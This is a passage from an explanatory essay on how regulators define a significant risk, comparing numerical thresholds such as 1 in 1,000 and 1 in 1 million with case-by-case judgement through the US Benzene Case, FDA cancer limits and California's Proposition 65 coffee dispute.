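# When Is a Risk Significant? Numerical Thresholds and Judgement in Context

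## What it means to call a risk significant

In health and safety regulation, a significant risk is one serious enough to call for action, or at least consideration. Officials disagree widely about where significance begins. Suppose a chemical adds 1 in 100,000 to a person's lifetime chance of getting cancer. In California, a business must warn people before exposing them to a listed carcinogen, unless it can show that the exposure poses "no significant risk". Under the California Code of Regulations, an exposure meets that standard if it is calculated to cause no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed over a 70-year lifetime, so this chemical is just within the limit.

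A drug residue in meat with the same risk, 1 in 100,000, would fail the US Food and Drug Administration's test. The agency equates "no significant increase in the risk of cancer" with a lifetime risk of 1 in 1 million, a figure still in force in August 2026 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987). *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks* (Sadowitz and Graham, 1995) describes other American standards of the time. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration generally used 1 in 1,000 as its benchmark for workers, a hundred times the risk of this chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency accepted risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million at abandoned waste sites, and let site managers decide whether to clean up sites within that range. Air regulators in southern California had proposed to call a risk of 1 in 100,000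 significant, although the same figure exempted businesses in the state from giving a warning.

Some of this variation is only apparent, because regulators make different assumptions about toxicity and exposure. Two risks estimated at 1 in 100,000 may therefore differ in actual size. Even so, Sadowitz and Graham thought it unrealistic to seek a single number, because officials also consider factors such as how many people face the risk and how much it would cost to control.

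### Hazards, risks and the people exposed

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a chemical, an asteroid or an AI model. A risk is the chance that a hazard causes harm, combined with the size of that harm. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, draws much the same distinction in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). A company that stores a flammable substance can lower the risk by keeping less of it or storing it better, even though the substance is still just as flammable.

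Risk analysts often multiply the probability of a harm by its size to get a single figure, the expected harm. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes this as the standard meaning of "risk" in their profession. Multiplying loses information that people may care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares two options: a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first and 0.0005 in the second, so anyone who minimises expected deaths must choose the second. A person who especially wants to avoid disasters may reasonably choose the first.

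Individual risk is the chance that one exposed person suffers the harm. Societal risk is the expected number, or the distribution, of people harmed. (HSE uses the term more narrowly, for the concern that many people may die in one event.) The two measures can favour different choices, as in a case Hansson describes. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who would have a 0.9 chance of dying, or release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, who would each have a 0.001 chance. Releasing the gas would cause ten expected deaths, compared with 0.9 from sending in the repairman, but the repairman's individual risk would be 900 times that of any neighbour. Hansson argues that a rational manager may still refuse to send him in, because it would be unfair to him.

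Lifetime risk is the added probability that a person with a stated exposure suffers the harm during their life. Small lifetime risks are usually calculated, because nobody can count the cases. Hansson's rule of thumb is that studies of disease in human populations reliably detect an increase only when it is at least a tenth of the usual rate. If one person in ten gets the disease without the exposure, an added lifetime risk of 1 in 100 can go unnoticed, even though it is a thousand times the risk of the chemical in the example.

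Background risk is the risk of the same kind of harm without the hazard in question. HSE puts the background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. A de minimis risk is one that some consider small enough to ignore. A risk can be too large to be de minimis but too small to be significant, and Sadowitz and Graham found that American regulators treated risks in this range as a matter of discretion.

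Salience is how strongly a possibility holds the attention of those who judge it. Heavy news coverage of an airline crash, for instance, can make people far more aware of the risk of flying. Hansson gives an example in which he opens a revolver, checks it and says that he knows it is empty. Somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, and he refuses. He now takes seriously a possibility he had dismissed, although his evidence has not changed. Hansson explains the change by the higher stakes, so the example does not show that attention alone can make a risk significant.

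### Three views of significance

On the fixed-cutoff view, a risk is significant if and only if the probability of a harm of at least size *m* is at least *p*, with the same *m* and *p* everywhere. If *H* stands for the size of the harm, the condition is:

P(*H* ≥ *m*) ≥ *p*

For example, *m* might be one case of cancer and *p* a lifetime probability of 1 in 100,000. HSE uses a criterion of this form for industrial accidents, regarding the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. But HSE applies the criterion directly only to major industrial installations, and warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The fixed-cutoff view makes a stronger claim, because it applies the same cutoff everywhere.

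An adjusted cutoff is also a number, but its value depends on the context, so *p* becomes *p*(*c*) for a context *c*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted one in 1986. Under its safety goal, living within ten miles of a nuclear plant should raise a person's risk of dying of cancer by no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Sadowitz and Graham report this limit as about 2 in 1 million a year. If cancer deaths from other causes halved, the permitted risk would halve too.

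Case judgement means weighing several factors without a number that decides the outcome. HSE's general test for a significant hazard combines case judgement with a comparison to background risk. HSE treats a hazard as significant unless the risk is extremely low or negligible compared with the background risk and the hazard also raises no societal concern. An official can calculate, at least roughly, whether the first condition is met, but has to judge the second.

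The disagreement among American agencies is weak evidence against a fixed cutoff. Sadowitz and Graham attribute much of it to strong personalities and bureaucratic power, which have no bearing on what makes a risk significant. A better test would hold the probability and the harm constant and change one other feature, such as consent. Hansson thinks it matters morally whether a person who seeks a fortune risks their own life or somebody else's. If well-informed people still judge the two risks in such a pair differently after checking the figures, a fixed cutoff is the wrong account of significance. If the difference disappears once they see both risks in the same units, the fixed cutoff gains support.

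An adjusted cutoff works well when an official could write down the rules for adjusting it in advance. For example, HSE suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker's risk of death, and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Here, one known feature of the case changes the limit by a factor of ten. But if every new case needed a new adjustment, using an adjusted cutoff would be the same as judging case by case.

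The argument for judging risks case by case depends on there being cases where the estimated risk is low but people still have good reason to act. Gas in British homes seems to be one. Between 1994 and 1999 the public's average yearly risk of death from gas was 1 in 1,510,000, below the 1 in 1 million that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. HSE still responded with firm enforcement and publicity about safety checks, because some landlords were skipping the checks and endangering their tenants. HSE's explanation is that societal concern overrode the averaged figures. A supporter of cutoffs can reply that the average was the wrong figure to use, since those tenants faced a higher risk than the population as a whole. The argument for case-by-case judgement would be weaker if assessors given the same evidence often reached opposite conclusions, or if their conclusions depended almost entirely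 on publicity.

### A definition and a decision rule

A numerical threshold can be a good rule for an institution to use in deciding whether a risk is significant, even if it fails as a definition of significance. Similarly, a voting age of 18 works as a rule because age is easy to check and hard to dispute, even though people do not mature overnight on a birthday.

There are good reasons to doubt that any number could define a significant risk. Hansson reports that 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million are the most commonly proposed levels at which a lethal risk becomes a concern, but says that neither is an objective or scientific limit. People have accepted risks at these levels, but that does not prove the risks are acceptable. Hansson also considers the philosopher Robert Nozick's question of how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing that risk no longer violates the victim's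 rights. He finds nothing in theories of rights that would fix such a limit, so it would have to come from outside them.

California's Proposition 65, a warning law that voters passed in 1986, exempted exposures that pose "no significant risk" but didn't define the phrase. State officials made a risk of 1 in 100,000 the rule, but allowed other levels where public health required them. In 1990 they added cooking and chlorine disinfection as examples. The California Health and Welfare Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that cooking kills dangerous bacteria but also forms small amounts of carcinogens, and that some customers might undercook their meals if every seller of cooked food posted a warning. When one commenter asked for a specific limit for cooking, the agency declined because the exception existed out of "dissatisfaction with an absolute dividing line".

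The current wording also reads more like a rule than a definition. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 27 § 25701*, an exposure below the calculated level "shall be deemed to pose no significant risk", and a business may still use other evidence or levels to show that an exposure meets that standard.

A fixed threshold is predictable and cheap to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made this argument when an environmental group sued in 2015 to overturn the state's fixed level for lead. In *California Court of Appeal Upholds Lead Safe Harbor Under Proposition 65*, the chamber says that companies would otherwise have to put a warning on every product that contains any lead or spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to establish their own level. The chamber represents firms that benefit from the fixed level, so its estimate deserves some caution, but the general point holds because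 somebody has to pay for each separate assessment.

Pressure is also less likely to sway a published threshold than an official's discretion, which matters if personalities and bureaucratic power shape decisions as much as Sadowitz and Graham believe. It can still influence how analysts calculate the risk. They commonly assume that risk at low doses is proportional to exposure, so assuming a tenth of the exposure gives a tenth of the risk. Michigan's regulators addressed part of this problem by prescribing, in their air pollution rules, the statistical model that analysts must use.

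### The same risk in different units

A numerical threshold needs a unit, such as risk per year or risk per lifetime. If *q* is a small yearly risk, the risk over a 70-year lifetime is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁷⁰, which is very close to 70*q*. A lifetime risk of 1 in 1 million is thus a yearly risk of about 1.4 in 100 million. Multiplying either risk by the number of people exposed gives the expected number of cases over that period. The table shows the expected cases for a town of 10,000 and for a country of 340 million, roughly the population of the United States, assuming everyone has the same exposure.

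| Unit | Lifetime risk of 1 in 1 million | Lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One person, each year | 1.4 in 100 million | 1.4 in 10 million |
| Town of 10,000, cases over 70 years | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Country of 340 million, cases over 70 years | 340 | 3,400 |
| Country of 340 million, cases each year | about 5 | about 49 |

The same risk can seem negligible or serious depending on how it is described. The Open University's teaching material on risk compares one in a million to 30 seconds in a year, which sounds like nothing, but the same risk described as five people a year with cancer sounds like a matter for a regulator.

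The choice of unit can also change whether a risk counts as significant under a fixed cutoff. Let *m* be one case of cancer and *p* be 1 in 1,000. If each person has a lifetime risk of 1 in 1 million, the risk to a single person is far below the cutoff. In the town, the chance of at least one case is about 1 in 100, which is above it. In the country, at least one case is practically certain. A supporter of the fixed cutoff can solve this problem by specifying whose harm counts and over what period, but then has to defend that choice as well as the number.

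Comparisons between countries also need care, because their thresholds can cover different periods and different harms. The British HSE's guideline of 1 in 1 million is a yearly risk of death, equal to about 7 in 100,000 over 70 years. The FDA's 1 in 1 million is a lifetime risk of cancer, so the British figure is about seventy times as high. The gap in the risk of death is even larger, because some cancer patients survive.

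American agencies have also applied the lifetime figure of 1 in 1 million to different groups. Sadowitz and Graham note that the FDA used it to protect some 200 million meat consumers, while several EPA offices used it to protect one hypothetical person with the highest possible exposure. If all 200 million consumers were at the limit, about 200 would get cancer from the exposure over their lifetimes. If only the EPA's most exposed person is at the limit and everyone else is well below it, the expected number of cases may be close to zero.

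## Benzene at work: the US Supreme Court's test of significant risk

OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000 for workers comes from an example in a court opinion. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), often called the Benzene Case, the US Supreme Court struck down a new limit on benzene in workplace air. Four justices held that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit, which it had not done. Three of them also gave an example of a risk that was clearly not significant and an example of a risk, 1 in 1,000, that a reasonable person might well act on.

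### How OSHA arrived at 1 part per million

Benzene is a colourless liquid that evaporates quickly. It is an ingredient of petrol, and manufacturers use it in solvents and pesticides. Breathing air with 20,000 parts per million (ppm) of benzene can kill within minutes, and long exposure above 250 ppm can damage the organs that form blood. From 1971 the federal limit was 10 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day. In 1978 OSHA cut it to 1 ppm because it had concluded that benzene also causes leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells.

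The oil industry did not dispute that benzene causes cancer, but the clearest evidence came from exposures far above 10 ppm. OSHA's research arm, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers at two Ohio plants, compared with an expected 1.4. Its researchers first reported exposures of no more than 15 ppm, but a 1948 state report had recorded well over 100 ppm at one of the plants. OSHA conceded that it could not link the deaths to any particular exposure level.

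A study by Dow Chemical found leukaemia deaths at exposures closer to the old limit. Three of 594 workers had died of leukaemia, against an expected 0.2, and the three appeared never to have breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. Dow's researchers declined to treat this as proof, because all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and there were no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures to benzene.

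OSHA's general policy on carcinogens presumed that no exposure is safe unless somebody proves otherwise, so the agency did not need to settle the effects of exposure at 10 ppm. It read the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 as requiring the lowest feasible limit, meaning the lowest that industries could achieve with available technology and still survive. OSHA chose 1 ppm for practical reasons. It was roughly the lowest concentration that simple instruments could detect, and a lower limit might have forced employers to remove benzene already present in the outdoor air, where concentrations reached 0.5 ppm in some places.

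OSHA estimated that employers would have to invest about $266 million in equipment and spend up to $205 million on running costs in the first year, then about $34 million a year. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene as a result. An industry witness calculated that the change would prevent at most two deaths every six years. OSHA rejected the calculation but gave no figure of its own, concluding only that the benefits were "likely to be appreciable".

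### "Safe" and "risk-free"

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, which is the leading opinion on the winning side when no opinion has a majority. He began with the Act's definition of a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He reasoned that a standard can be necessary to make a workplace safe only if the workplace is unsafe, and that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Driving a car and breathing city air both carry some risk, but few people would call them unsafe. Before setting any permanent standard, OSHA therefore had to find that a workplace posed a significant risk and that a change in practices could reduce it.

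Stevens also argued that under OSHA's reading, which required only proof that a substance causes cancer at some dose, the agency could impose enormous costs on employers for little or no benefit. The research institute had listed 2,415 potential workplace carcinogens. He added that OSHA had not fully followed its own policy, since it excused employers from regular monitoring and medical examinations where benzene stayed below 0.5 ppm. On OSHA's own assumptions, some workers exposed to those levels were still at risk.

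OSHA objected that it would have to wait for workers to die before it could act. Stevens replied that it needed to show only that a significant risk was more likely than not, a requirement he wrote "is not a mathematical straitjacket". The agency could also interpret the data cautiously, as long as reputable scientific opinion supported its assumptions.

He gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water "clearly could not be considered significant". But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person "might well consider the risk significant" and try to reduce it.

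Stevens left OSHA to decide which risks between these two were significant. In a footnote he accepted that calling a particular level of risk significant would rest "largely on policy considerations", although OSHA would need substantial evidence that the risk was at that level. In effect, he required OSHA to judge each case, with a number at each end of the range as a guide. Chief Justice Warren Burger joined the opinion but wrote separately that OSHA had to quantify a risk well enough to explain why it was significant. He added, "Precisely what this means is difficult to say."

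Five of the nine justices voted to strike down the limit, but only Stevens, Burger and Justice Potter Stewart endorsed the part of the opinion that contains the two examples. Justice Lewis Powell accepted the requirement of significant risk but did not join that part. Justice William Rehnquist voted to strike down the limit because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic policy choice to the Secretary of Labor, who is responsible for OSHA.

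### Powell on costs and Marshall on who decides

Powell thought OSHA had to find a significant risk and also show that the economic effects of a standard bore a reasonable relationship to its benefits. He argued that thousands of substances pose risks that people could fairly call significant. If a regulator ignored costs, he reasoned, it might use up an industry's resources on reducing one risk by a speculative amount while other significant risks went unregulated. Workers could then end up less safe overall.

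OSHA estimated that the benzene limit would initially cost about $1,390 for each worker protected in rubber manufacturing and $82,000 in the part of the refining industry that produces benzene. If workers in both industries faced the same risk, a cutoff on probability would treat the two industries alike, while Powell's test might justify the limit only for rubber. Stevens left open whether the Act required OSHA to weigh costs.

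Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought Congress had already decided the matter when it told the Secretary to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health". He argued that Stevens had overridden this specific instruction with a condition of his own, which Stevens claimed to find in a general definition. Marshall also thought facts could at most describe a risk statistically, so deciding whether it was tolerable was a matter of policy. Congress had given that decision to the Secretary, and Marshall feared judges would substitute their own idea of significance.

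Marshall also objected to requiring numbers because any estimate of the risk at low levels would depend on assumptions he considered arbitrary. He argued that the requirement would either paralyse the Secretary or "force him to deceive the public" with figures too speculative to support a realistic assessment. In the meantime, workers would bear the burden of the scientific uncertainty. He thought the benzene risk was already significant in the ordinary sense of the word, since there was some direct evidence of harm near 10 ppm and many experts had inferred a danger at low levels from the harm at higher ones.

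Stevens answered part of this objection well: the size of the risk did not matter under OSHA's policy, so the agency had little reason to attempt even a rough estimate. Marshall's objection is stronger where nobody can make a reasonable estimate. A fixed cutoff cannot be applied to a hazard whose probability is unknown, so the law has to establish who bears the burden of that uncertainty. Powell took a middle position and would have let OSHA rely on the weight of expert opinion if it could show that no known method gave a reasonable estimate.

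### The two examples in the same unit

Stevens's examples look far apart, since one in a thousand is a million times as large as one in a billion. But he gave the risk of the water per drink and the risk of the petrol vapour for regular exposure. Suppose that a person takes eight drinks of chlorinated water a day for 70 years, and that each drink adds the same small risk:

8 × 365 × 70 = 204,400 drinks

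204,400 × 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 1/4,900

The risk that "clearly could not be considered significant" adds up to about 1 in 4,900 over a lifetime, roughly a fifth of the risk in the petrol example.

A total risk can also be converted into a risk per shift. A person who works 250 shifts a year for 45 years works 11,250 shifts. If regular exposure means a working life of this length, a total risk of 1 in 1,000 is about 1 in 11 million per shift.

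Stevens took the industry witness's estimate of two deaths every six years to apply to about 30,000 workers, so each worker's risk would be 1 in 90,000 a year, or 1 in 2,000 over 45 years. This is an average at the exposures of the time, many of which were well below 10 ppm, so a worker who breathed 10 ppm throughout would face a higher risk. Even the estimate that industry used to argue against the new limit therefore implies an average risk more than twice the lifetime risk in the water example.

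| Risk of death | Per drink or shift | Over a lifetime or working life |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorinated water, in Stevens's example | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 4,900 |
| Benzene at work, from the industry witness's estimate | about 1 in 22 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Petrol vapour, in Stevens's example | about 1 in 11 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Other agencies would regulate a lifetime risk of 1 in 4,900 in drinking water. In its *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality*, Health Canada considers risks from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 "essentially negligible", and 1 in 4,900 is about 20 times the top of that range. The Minnesota Department of Health bases its cancer limit for benzene in groundwater, 2 micrograms per litre, on an added lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000. These agencies count cases of cancer while Stevens counted deaths, so the real gap is wider. If all 340 million people in the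 United States drank water with a risk of 1 in 4,900, about 990 of them would die from it each year.

In Stevens's defence, his odds were hypothetical and applied to a single drink, which nobody would regulate. A cutoff for lifetime risk would also avoid the problem. Keeping the lifetime risk at 1 in 1 million would require odds of about 1 in 204 billion per drink.

The choice of unit may not explain all of the example's appeal, though. Chlorine kills germs in water, and readers who agree with Stevens may be thinking of this benefit as well as the odds. A contaminant with no benefit would be a better example for testing a cutoff.

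### From an example to a benchmark

In 1978 OSHA said it lacked the data to work out how the risk of leukaemia changes with exposure to benzene, but better evidence was available by 1987. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987) used old air samples to estimate each worker's cumulative exposure in ppm-years, so that 40 ppm-years could mean 4 years at 10 ppm or 40 years at 1 ppm. Leukaemia deaths were only 9% above the expected number among workers with less than 40 ppm-years, about three times the expected number between 40 and 199 ppm-years, and 66 times the expected number at the highest exposures.

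OSHA issued the 1 ppm limit again in September 1987. Its rule, *Benzene* (1987), also set a short-term limit of 5 ppm, and both limits took effect that December. In the years between the two rules, an estimated 9,600 American workers breathed air with 1 to 10 ppm of benzene and another 370 breathed air with more than 10 ppm, according to *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*.

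This time the limit remained in place. According to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in The Synergist, a magazine for workplace health specialists, OSHA predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm. If risk is proportional to exposure, the old limit of 10 ppm would mean about 100 deaths per 1,000, a hundred times the risk in Stevens's petrol example.

Even the new limit of 1 ppm left a risk ten times the 1 in 1,000 in that example. OSHA stopped there because it judged that industry could not feasibly go lower. If risk is again assumed to be proportional to exposure, reducing it to 1 in 1,000 would have required a limit of 0.1 ppm, which is less than the benzene in some outdoor air, according to the evidence before the Court. The finding of significant risk allowed OSHA to lower the limit, but feasibility determined how far. The 1 ppm limit was still in force in July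 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

According to H2O's *Benzene*, part of an online casebook for law students, OSHA tried to make all its later regulations conform to the plurality's language. *Occupational Exposure to 1,3-Butadiene* (1996), for instance, cut the limit for another industrial chemical from 1,000 ppm to 1 ppm after OSHA determined from animal and human data that the old limit did not adequately protect workers. By then, Sadowitz and Graham had described 1 in 1,000 as OSHA's general benchmark.

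Marshall was certain that the plurality's approach would "not stand the test of time", but OSHA still works under it. OSHA's *Benzene* (2025), a proposal to change the rules on respirators, quotes Stevens's test and relies on the agency's 1987 finding of significant risk. OSHA later reopened the proposal for public comment until 27 August 2026, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA reopens benzene comment period* (2026).

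OSHA's use of 1 in 1,000 can be interpreted in more than one way. Nothing in the plurality opinion supports treating the figure as a definition, which would mean that a risk of 1 in 1,100 could not be significant. Stevens said only that a reasonable person "might well" act on a risk of 1 in 1,000, and he left the decision on smaller risks to OSHA. The figure could instead be a floor below which OSHA chooses not to regulate. The 1987 benzene rule cannot confirm this, since the estimated risks were well above 1 in 1,000 at both the old limit and the new one.

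The third possibility is that OSHA uses the 1 in 1,000 figure because it is a safe argument in court. Employers can challenge any new standard, and OSHA lost the benzene case because it had not found a significant risk, so it has good reason to prefer risks that match an example the justices gave in that ruling. This explanation fits the history best, although it rests on OSHA's incentives more than on any statement of its motives. It could also produce a floor in practice, because OSHA can write only a few rules and will tend to choose the ones that are easiest to defend. The clearest test would be a chemical with a working-lifetime risk of, say, 1 in 5,000 and a cheap way to reduce it. If OSHA regulated the chemical and a court upheld the rule, 1 in 1,000 could no longer be called a floor.

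## Lifetime cancer limits: one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 10,000

The best-known limit for the general public, a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1 million, began as an illustration, as did OSHA's benchmark for workers. In 1961, two American scientists used a risk of 1 in 100 million to show how a calculation worked, and the FDA later raised the figure to 1 in 1 million. Other regulators settled on 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, and they differ on what should happen when a hazard exceeds the limit.

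### How the FDA arrived at one in a million

In 1958 Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. It later passed similar bans on dyes and on drugs for farm animals, and FDA (2010) calls all three provisions Delaney clauses. Under an exception to the animal drug ban, the FDA may approve a drug that causes cancer if an approved test finds no residue of it in the meat. The exception mattered for diethylstilbestrol (DES), a hormone that farmers gave to cattle to make them grow faster.

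The "no residue" standard became stricter as instruments improved. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter based on a 1984 conference paper, notes that chemists could by then detect some substances at a few parts per trillion, amounts they would have missed a decade earlier. A drug could therefore become illegal because of better detection, even if the amount of residue in the meat had not changed. The FDA needed another way to decide when a residue was small enough to count as none.

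The method it chose originated in a food scare. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a weedkiller that causes cancer turned up in American cranberries, and the government advised people not to buy them. According to Kelly's *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991), officials then asked the National Cancer Institute to help work out which doses of such chemicals were safe.

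Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, argued that no experiment can prove a dose absolutely safe. Suppose 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour. If each mouse's true risk is *P*, the chance of this result is (1 − *P*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 1% when *P* is 0.045. A tumour-free result in 100 mice is therefore compatible with a risk of 4.5%. Showing directly that the risk is below 1 in 100 million would take about 460 million tumour-free mice. Mantel and Bryan also warned that an inflexible demand for absolute safety could backfire, because officials would accept a clean result in 100 or 1,000 animals as proof.

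Mantel and Bryan proposed choosing a tiny risk to count as "virtual safety" and calculating the dose that would produce it. They expressed each risk as an area in the tail of a bell curve. A risk of 4.5% is the area beyond 1.695 standard deviations from the centre, and 1 in 100 million is the area beyond 5.612. They assumed that every tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk out by at least one standard deviation, which was cautious because most experiments showed a steeper fall. Going from 4.5% to 1 in 100 million is a move of 3.917 standard deviations, so the dose has to fall by a factor of 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

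The paper presents 1 in 100 million as an assumption and adds that other definitions could be used, depending on conditions. When Kelly asked Mantel how he had chosen the figure, Mantel replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

The FDA proposed the same figure for animal drugs in 1973, and it too described the level as arbitrary but conservative. In 1977 it raised the permitted risk to 1 in 1 million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of research notes that quotes the agency's official notices, records its reasons. Many commenters had called the lower figure needlessly strict, and the FDA agreed that it restricted useful products without a substantial gain in public health.

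In 1979 the FDA set two criteria for its cancer risk limit. The limit should not significantly increase people's risk of cancer, but should otherwise be as high as possible, so that farmers and food companies could use the drugs and additives that Congress had meant to allow. Outsiders suggested limits from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA found it "difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000" and chose the more cautious. The limit therefore already reflected a judgement about how useful the products were.

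When the FDA issued its final rule in 1987, it reported a clear consensus that risks of about 1 in 1 million were insignificant, according to *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule*, a set of notes on the official record. Some commenters thought 1 in 100,000 or even 1 in 10,000 might also be insignificant, but there was less agreement about those levels. The consensus supports treating 1 in 1 million as low enough to ignore, but it does not show that higher risks are significant.

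Kelly, a toxicology consultant who argued against the 1 in 1 million standard, thinks later officials misunderstood it. By her account, the FDA meant the figure as "essentially zero", a level below which nobody need look further, and officials at waste sites then adopted it as the highest risk they would accept. She compares this to deciding that a car moving at one mile per hour is practically stationary and then making one mile per hour the speed limit. She believed the standard had cost billions of dollars at waste sites. In 1991 she asked the White House, the EPA, the FDA, Greenpeace and many others where the figure had come from. None could cite a source, though one person guessed that officials had liked the sound of the phrase.

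She identifies a real error with her comparison, because a risk too small to investigate is different from the largest risk worth tolerating. She goes too far in calling the number completely arbitrary, because the FDA gave reasons for it in its notices, even if those reasons would also have supported a nearby round number. Some regulators have set the two levels separately. Under a New Jersey policy for waste incinerators that Kelly quotes, a new source's risk is negligible below 1 in 1 million and unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, and officials judge anything in between case by case.

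### From a dose to a lifetime risk

How strict a rule is depends on both the permitted risk and the method regulators use to estimate risk at doses far below those in the experiments. The choice of method can matter more than the choice of permitted risk. Mantel and Bryan used a bell curve, but American agencies later preferred a straight line, on which risk is proportional to dose.

In the earlier example, none of the 100 mice had a tumour, but the risk at the tested dose could be as high as 4.5%. For each method, the table shows how much smaller than the tested dose a "safe" dose would have to be.

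| Permitted lifetime risk | Bell curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 8,300 times smaller | 4.5 million times smaller |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,100 times smaller | 45,000 times smaller |

On the bell curve, permitting a hundred times the risk raises the safe dose only about sevenfold. In this example, the straight line at 1 in 1 million is about five times as strict as the bell curve at 1 in 100 million, so a final rule using the straight line would have been stricter than the original proposal, although it permitted a risk a hundred times as high. Sadowitz and Graham say the FDA changed the number because it moved to the more protective straight line. The dates do not quite fit, since the 1977 rule still used Mantel and Bryan's method, but the FDA had switched to a straight line by 1987.

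With a straight line, the calculation for a single chemical is short. Let *q* be its cancer potency, meaning the added lifetime risk for each milligram per kilogram of body weight that a person takes in every day. If *d* is the daily dose in milligrams and *w* is body weight in kilograms, then:

lifetime risk = *q* × *d* / *w*

Acrylamide is a useful example. It forms when people fry potatoes, bake bread or roast coffee beans, and it causes cancer in laboratory animals. The EPA long put its potency at 4.5 and lowered the estimate to 0.5 in 2010. Suppose a 70-kilogram person drinks one cup of coffee a day for 70 years, and each cup contains 2 micrograms (0.002 milligrams) of acrylamide. On the older estimate, the lifetime risk is:

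4.5 × 0.002 / 70 ≈ 0.00013, or about 1 in 7,800

The calculated lifetime risk is about 1 in 70,000 on the newer estimate. Someone who drank the same coffee for only 35 years would have half the lifetime dose, and so half the risk.

A regulator sets a limit by running the calculation backwards, from a permitted risk to a daily dose:

| Permitted lifetime risk | Daily dose if potency is 4.5 | Daily dose if potency is 0.5 |
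|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.016 micrograms | 0.14 micrograms |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.16 micrograms | 1.4 micrograms |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 micrograms | 14 micrograms |

Under the older estimate, the cup with 2 micrograms exceeds all three limits. Under the newer one, it exceeds the first two but contains only a seventh of the dose allowed by the third. The EPA's revision changed the permitted dose ninefold, almost as much as the tenfold difference between one row of the table and the next.

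These figures are cautious estimates, and the true risk could be much lower or even zero. In a 1987 ruling, Judge Robert Bork complained that straight-line estimates "show some risk at every level because of the rules of arithmetic". A person who exceeds a calculated limit therefore does not necessarily face a risk of the stated size.

### Coffee under Proposition 65

California's official level for acrylamide is 0.2 micrograms a day, close to the 0.16 in the table for a risk of 1 in 100,000. An ordinary cup of coffee contains several times as much. Under Proposition 65, a company that sells coffee without a cancer warning therefore needs another way to show that the exposure poses no significant risk.

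In 2010 the Council for Education and Research on Toxics, a non-profit, sued Starbucks and dozens of other coffee companies for failing to warn customers. The companies relied on the state's exception for cooking, but in 2018 a judge in Los Angeles ruled that they had not proved their case.

State officials then settled the matter with a regulation, effective in 2019, which says that the listed carcinogens created by roasting beans and brewing coffee pose no significant risk of cancer. The officials cited a large body of research on coffee drinkers. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, had reviewed these studies and found inadequate evidence that coffee causes cancer, along with signs that it may lower the risk of liver and womb cancer.

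The trial court dismissed the case because of the new regulation. A state appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022, and the California Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2023, which ended the coffee case. The dispute over other foods continued in federal court. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled that California could not require its usual cancer warning for acrylamide in food, because forcing companies to state a disputed scientific claim violated their right to free speech.

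The coffee rule seems to support case judgement, since officials declared a risk insignificant even though the calculation put it above the state's own limit. A supporter of fixed cutoffs could argue that the calculation covered only acrylamide, and coffee contains hundreds of other substances. If coffee as a whole does not raise the risk of cancer, its drinkers never exceeded the limit. On this view, officials corrected an estimate without changing the standard.

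That account works well for coffee because researchers have studied so many coffee drinkers. It would not cover every use of the cooking exception, because undercooked meals would still be a concern even if the estimated cancer risk were exactly right.

### Vinyl chloride and the EPA's 1 in 10,000

In 1976 the EPA limited factory emissions of vinyl chloride, a gas that is used to make plastics and causes a rare liver cancer. The Clean Air Act required the agency to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety", but the EPA could not find a level of exposure that was certainly harmless. It thought a ban might close a whole industry, so it set the limit at the lowest emissions that the best available equipment could achieve.

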